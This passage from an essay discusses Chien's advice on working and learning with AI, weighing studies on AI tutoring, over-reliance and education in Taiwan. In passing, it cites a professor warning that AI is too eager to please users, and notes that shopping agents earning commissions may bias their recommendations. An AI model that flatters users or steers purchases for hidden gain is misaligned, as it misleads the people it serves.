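Chien's argument about market size applies to teams as well, since a company of ten faces the same small home market as a company of one. His example from China also weakens the argument. He described a merchant in Yiwu who once sold only within China because of language barriers, but who can now use AI agents to serve customers in dozens of languages. A merchant in Taiwan could do the same. His argument about professional services is better, because a person working alone has to buy services that a team would handle itself.

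Some Taiwanese software companies have succeeded abroad despite the lack of support. Appier, on whose board Chien sits, sells AI software for marketing and has listed in Japan, which fits his advice to look abroad. CyberLink, based in New Taipei, sells video software around the world. Both have large teams, so neither is evidence for one-person companies. A few successes also don't show how many other companies failed. Chien recalls that Taiwan had some of Asia's leading internet services twenty years ago, but hardly any became global companies.

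He was more hopeful about software in his 2025 radio interview. 紀 and 張 report him saying that Taiwan could gradually move from manufacturing to software services. His example was TSMC, which ran its Nanjing plant remotely during the pandemic, when its engineers could not travel there. That kind of software depends on hardware expertise, so the two positions differ less than they seem to.

Serval Robotics, a start-up at the Meet Taipei fair, is an example of what he has in mind. It uses an AI agent platform to turn a customer's requirements into a custom robot, and aims to cut development time from more than a year to between a few weeks and three months, according to BusinessNext's *簡立峰：硬體是台灣最大護城河！澳洲新創一年訪台5次，為何想在台灣製造AR眼鏡* (2026). The company is negotiating with an American customer over a six-legged robot that would inspect the spaces under houses.

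Hardware may need smaller teams than Chien thinks, at least at the beginning. Extruct's solo founders include one who makes tankless diving gear, and Hamamoto found a median team size of two in a group of companies, 23% of them industrial. It gets harder when a founder has to turn a prototype into thousands of identical products. Minimis, an Australian start-up that makes display glasses for athletes, has reached that stage, and its technical chief visited Taipei five times in 2026 while looking for a manufacturer. A founder working alone in Taiwan would have such manufacturers nearby, so the island's hardware industry is an argument for one-person companies as well as for teams.

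## Preparing for work and daily life with AI

Chien's advice to individuals begins with how to ask a question. On his January 2026 slides, he compares two ways of asking an AI system how to prepare for a marathon. The weak version contains only the question "How do I prepare for a marathon?" In the better one, the user tells the AI to act as a sports coach, explains that they are a beginner who has never entered a marathon but wants to finish one in six months, and then asks how to prepare.

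Each addition rules out answers that wouldn't help this runner. A coach would give a training plan rather than a history of the marathon. A beginner can't start with 50 kilometres a week. Someone who only wants to finish can skip most of the speed training, and six months leaves about 26 weeks to build up the distance. In 2023, Chien told 新聞真假掰 that users should also say what they don't want and what else the system should consider. The runner could mention an old knee injury, or that only three mornings a week are free.

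Someone who asks the marathon question assumes that a beginner should run a marathon in six months, but a good coach might suggest ten kilometres first. Chien ranks finding the problem above solving it, but his example doesn't show how to find it. The educator Lan Wei-ying (藍偉瑩) has an exercise for this, described in 新聞真假掰's *AI時代,懂得懷疑才問得好!* She has university students match a water-recycling project at TSMC to the United Nations' development goals, then asks whether TSMC was short of water when the project started. She thinks it wasn't, so the students have to work out why a company would prepare for a shortage it had never had.

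By June 2026 Chien had expanded his advice to four verbs, which 中央社 lists as ask, use, manage and create. He advised people to ask precisely, know which tool suits which situation, manage the quality of AI's work and create their own agents. He said that asking AI one question is copying, asking ten is learning and asking a hundred is creating. The number of questions is only a rough guide, since a pupil can ask ten times for a shorter essay and learn nothing. He also said that precise technical terms get deeper answers, so asking well requires some knowledge of the subject.

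### The tutor, the trainer and Nobita

Chien wants students to treat AI as a private tutor available 24 hours a day. His example is NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents the user supplies. A student can give it a lecture transcript and get a summary, explanations and likely exam questions. In 2023 he added that the system should lead a child to the answer in steps, because a child who is simply given the answer is copying.

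Chien uses two Japanese children's series to explain how people should relate to AI. In Pokémon, two trainers can start with the same creature and end up with very different ones, depending on how they train it. Chien said in 2025 that people should likewise train AI in their own way until it becomes their assistant, as 紀 and 張 report. An analyst might give it her best old reports, a list of mistakes it keeps making and the sources she trusts.

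Doraemon is a robot cat who pulls gadgets from his pocket whenever the schoolboy Nobita is in trouble. He also keeps reminding Nobita not to depend on him too much. Chien drew the same lesson about AI, saying that people who rely on it for everything won't necessarily become more capable. A year later he used the comparison more hopefully. According to 傅's June 2026 headline, Chien announced that Doraemon was on the way, along with a solution to Taiwan's low birth rate.

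### Brain outsourcing

Chien calls Nobita's habit brain outsourcing. On his slides, it progresses from calculation, memory and reading to learning, decisions and finally thought. He links it to the French philosopher Michel Serres, who wrote that young people carry part of their heads outside their bodies, in their devices. Serres was fairly cheerful about this because he thought it left more room for invention, but Chien uses the image as a warning. In 2023 he predicted that people would lose reading ability by always asking for summaries, and that the heaviest users might have fewer opinions of their own.

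People have relied on calculators for arithmetic for decades without much harm, partly because they can still notice a ridiculous result. A diner doesn't need to redo the sum to know that two bowls of noodles can't cost NT$9,000. But someone who lets AI choose between two job offers without first deciding what matters in a job has no way to tell whether it chose well.

*如何避免用 AI 反而學不到東西*, an ExplainThis newsletter for software engineers, describes a Cornell doctoral student's internship at Microsoft. Her collaborators asked AI agents to fix every problem and could not explain how their own system worked. When they met to help her, they typed prompts into their agents while she watched.

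Chien suggests that schools test pupils orally the next day on the reasoning behind their homework. This checks what pupils understood, whatever tools they used. Testing a class of 30 for five minutes each would take two and a half hours, but a teacher could question five pupils chosen at random, so that everyone has to be ready.

### Does AI help people learn?

A trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students shows the difference between AI that tutors and AI that gives answers. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, others with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who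 had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so the hints prevented the harm, but the gain in practice did not carry over to the exam.

Greg Kestin and colleagues reported a better result from Harvard in their 2025 paper *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. They taught 194 physics students one topic with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. However, the trial covered only two lessons and tested students immediately afterwards, and the instructors had carefully prepared the tutor's explanations. The result may not apply to a teenager using a general chatbot to meet a deadline.

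Taiwan has similar tutors. The physicist Wang Daw-wei (王道維) says one at National Tsing Hua University especially helps struggling students catch up, but the press release about his lecture, 中央社's *臺師大「AI時代的人才培育」線上講座 開啟學習的新視野* (2026), includes no measurements.

周祝瑛's *別讓孩子的大腦被AI外包了* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 54 people aged 18 to 39 wrote essays over four months, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. More than 80% of the ChatGPT group could not recall sentences they had produced minutes earlier, compared with about 10% of those who worked unaided. The ChatGPT group also showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. 周 presents this as evidence about adolescent brain development, although nobody under 18 took part. The study is often cited as proof that AI damages the brain, but the groups were small, and people naturally remember less of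 a text they didn't write. The recall result is good evidence that the ChatGPT users paid little attention to their essays, but not that they suffered lasting harm.

A more immediate risk of outsourcing decisions is that people adopt the AI's mistakes. ExplainThis also describes an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in which researchers randomly gave some participants an AI assistant and secretly made some of its answers wrong. When the assistant was wrong, its users tended to be wrong too, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Making several AI systems compete, as in Chien's tariff example, would catch some of these errors.

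### Soft skills and a second specialism

Chien expects soft skills to matter more than technical ones. He lists asking questions, self-expression, empathy, critical judgement, cooperation and leadership. Taiwanese schools divide education into moral, intellectual, physical, social and aesthetic parts, and he thinks they have concentrated on the intellectual part, which is what AI does best. He said in 2025 that Taiwanese people are very able individually but often work poorly together. In June 2026 he recommended team sports, because children learn to cooperate by winning and losing together.

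He offers no measurements for any of this, and AI can already imitate some soft skills in writing. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues had health professionals compare answers from ChatGPT and from doctors to 195 patients' questions on an internet forum. The professionals rated 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, but less than 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers writing short replies, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they treat patients in person. Still, it suggests that the part of a nurse's empathy that AI is least likely to replace is being in the room, noticing that a patient is frightened and doing something about it.

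Chien also wants people to become "π-shaped", meaning that they have two specialisms, whereas a "T-shaped" person has one deep specialism and some general knowledge. In 2023 he said that people who love a subject should pursue it to 90 points, and that most others should learn several subjects, each well enough to ask ChatGPT about it and understand the answer. By June 2026 he was recommending at least two specialisms and criticising high schools for making pupils choose between sciences and humanities so early. He argued that engineers can now use AI to design graphics and marketing managers can use it to write code.

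That argument also weakens the case for a second specialism. If AI lets every engineer produce passable graphic design, knowing a little design is no longer an advantage. A second field is worth years of study when knowledge of each field improves work in the other. For example, a nurse who also understands software can direct an agent to build a checklist for shift changes and notice that the checklist leaves out the patient's allergies.

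### From asking questions to finishing tasks

When Chien gave his 2023 interview, ChatGPT could only answer questions, so it made sense to focus on asking good ones. In his October 2026 column, he writes that learning should move "from Answers to Actions", because anyone can get an answer at the press of a button. He says people should finish something with AI, then combine finished pieces into harder tasks. The runner would now have an agent register them for the race, add the training sessions to a calendar and revise the plan after each week's runs.

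The same idea applies to people who already have jobs. According to 數位時代, his November talk was also for employees who use AI to change what they do and how they do it. The podcast notes compare this to starting a tiny business inside the company.

Chien expects creativity to matter more as skill at learning tools becomes less of an advantage. His estimate of three to five years for this shift is a guess, but tools that people can direct in ordinary language take less skill to learn, so that advantage should shrink. He describes creativity as accumulated curiosity, and thinks most small children have plenty of it until education standardises them. He still wants people to learn well, because he thinks good learners are more likely to become creative.

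In 陳祈安's *AI太會討好，成大教授劉世南示警* (2026), Liu Shih-nan (劉世南) of National Cheng Kung University warns that AI can make people individually more creative but their work more alike, because they all use the same systems. If Chien is right that customers will pay only for what is different, people should come up with their own ideas before opening a chatbot.

### Can school replace a first job?

American employers are already advertising fewer entry-level jobs. Chien asks how newcomers can become senior if nobody lets them make mistakes at work, and he proposes turning schools into simulated workplaces. Students would work on projects and tasks instead of going through a textbook chapter by chapter, perhaps from the first year of primary school. They would also choose the problems themselves.

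*別讓 AI 幫你交作業*, an essay on how newcomers learn, divides junior work into three functions: producing something the firm needs, letting the newcomer practise judgement, and showing the manager how good the newcomer is. A school project can provide the practice in judgement. AI could play a client who changes the brief halfway through or rejects the first draft, and students could repeat the exercise until they handle it well.

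Projects are less useful for showing an employer what someone can do, but they may still help. In 王柏林, 何杏研 and 趙藝婷's *AI時代，孩子該學甚麼？* (2026), a column from Hong Kong, personnel managers say finished work or a story of recovering from failure impresses them more than a beautifully written letter. But an employer would need to know how much of the project AI did, so the student should expect to explain it in person.

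A simulation also can't pay a wage, and mistakes made in it don't hurt real people. In jobs such as investing and consulting, a bad decision may take months to show, far longer than most school projects last. Medical schools use mannequins and actors, but new doctors still treat real patients under supervision before they work alone. It makes sense to use school projects to shorten the time a beginner needs at a firm, but someone still has to hire the beginner.

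Real problems make better projects than invented ones. 夏學理's *它是「AI」，你是心靈「頭手」* (2026) describes a course at National Taiwan University from 2008 to 2016, years before ChatGPT. Students collected gifts for children in remote areas and developed a brand for an indigenous community hit by a typhoon. 夏 attributes the value of this work to face-to-face argument and contact with the people concerned. A class that used AI to simulate the community would have missed that contact. The account is a teacher's recollection and doesn't show how the students' careers went.

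Starting at six is harder to defend. Children can run a market stall in class, but a child who can't subtract won't notice when AI gets the change wrong. The Turkish students were much older and still learned less when a chatbot solved the problems for them. Young children need to learn the basics alongside their projects and do some of the work without AI.

### Parents first, and the Confucian explanation

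Chien doesn't expect schools to change in time, so he wants parents to change first. In June 2026 he urged them to join educational experiments outside the regular system, because a new curriculum can take ten years. His 2023 advice is easier to follow. He suggested that when a child comes home, parents ask what is different from yesterday before looking at the test score.

On 21 May 2026 the education ministry launched a four-year plan worth NT$11.755 billion to bring AI teaching into all primary and secondary schools and give every pupil a tablet, according to TechNews 科技新報's *四年 117.5 億「AI 人才方舟」啟動！台灣掌握全球 90% AI 伺服器產能，教育端基礎建設如何承接？* (2026). Many pupils were already using AI before the plan. The education magazine 親子天下 put AI use among pupils and teachers above 90% in the invitation to its *2025 教育創新國際年會* (2025), but didn't explain how it arrived at the figure. Chien wants to change how teachers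 teach and what they reward, which money for tablets won't do by itself.

Relying on parents could also widen the 1:99 gap he warns about, because families with time and money will find it easiest to join experimental schools. In 2023 he said society had to work on the digital divide.

He blames part of the delay on Confucian culture. In the October column he writes that it stresses following, self-discipline and obedience, the opposite of what the AI era needs, and that Taiwanese pupils score well by thinking like their teacher. Culture is a weak explanation, though. In the OECD's 2022 PISA test of creative thinking among 15-year-olds, Singapore came first and South Korea was near the top, and both are usually considered Confucian societies. Taiwan scored only around the average, despite being among the best in mathematics. That result supports his criticism of Taiwanese schools, but a shared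 Confucian tradition can't explain why Singapore and South Korea did so much better.

The tradition is also more varied than he allows. In the *Analects*, Confucius warns that learning without thinking leads to confusion, which applies equally to brain outsourcing. Pupils also need self-discipline when a chatbot can do their homework in ten seconds. Chien himself doesn't always regard local habits as a handicap. In June 2026 he told a hospital audience that Taiwanese medical staff were well suited to AI because they adapt quickly and juggle many tasks.

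### Shopping, house-hunting and American data

Outside work, Chien expects AI agents to shop and look for jobs and homes for people. His slides divide AI shopping into searching by conversation, recommending products and paying, with services from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity as examples. He cites a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which 71% of consumers wanted generative AI in their shopping, though people who want help finding a product may not want software to pay for it.

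The marathon method works here too. A tenant can give an AI agent a budget, a district and a longest acceptable commute, and the agent can rule out hundreds of flats overnight. It can't learn from an advertisement that the bar downstairs stays open until three in the morning, so the tenant should still visit before paying a deposit. A shopper should ask who runs the agent, because a company that earns a commission has a reason to recommend some products over others.

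Chien also warned that AI's answers reflect where its training data comes from. In 2023 he said that ChatGPT might suggest a hamburger for breakfast, because most of its training data was in English and much of that was American. He said about 70% of online content was in English and no more than 2% in Chinese. He suggested that users tell ChatGPT they live in Taiwan and don't like greasy food. Current systems can search local websites, so such questions are less of a problem now, but in his January 2026 slides he still described large gaps in how Traditional Chinese models handle law, government, education and culture.

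Chien worries most about education and law, and calls a country's dependence on foreign models "national brain outsourcing". Training a model for Taiwan is a job for governments and companies, but individuals can protect themselves in the meantime. After a car accident, a driver in Taiwan should tell the AI where it happened, ask which Taiwanese law applies, and read that law before agreeing to a settlement.
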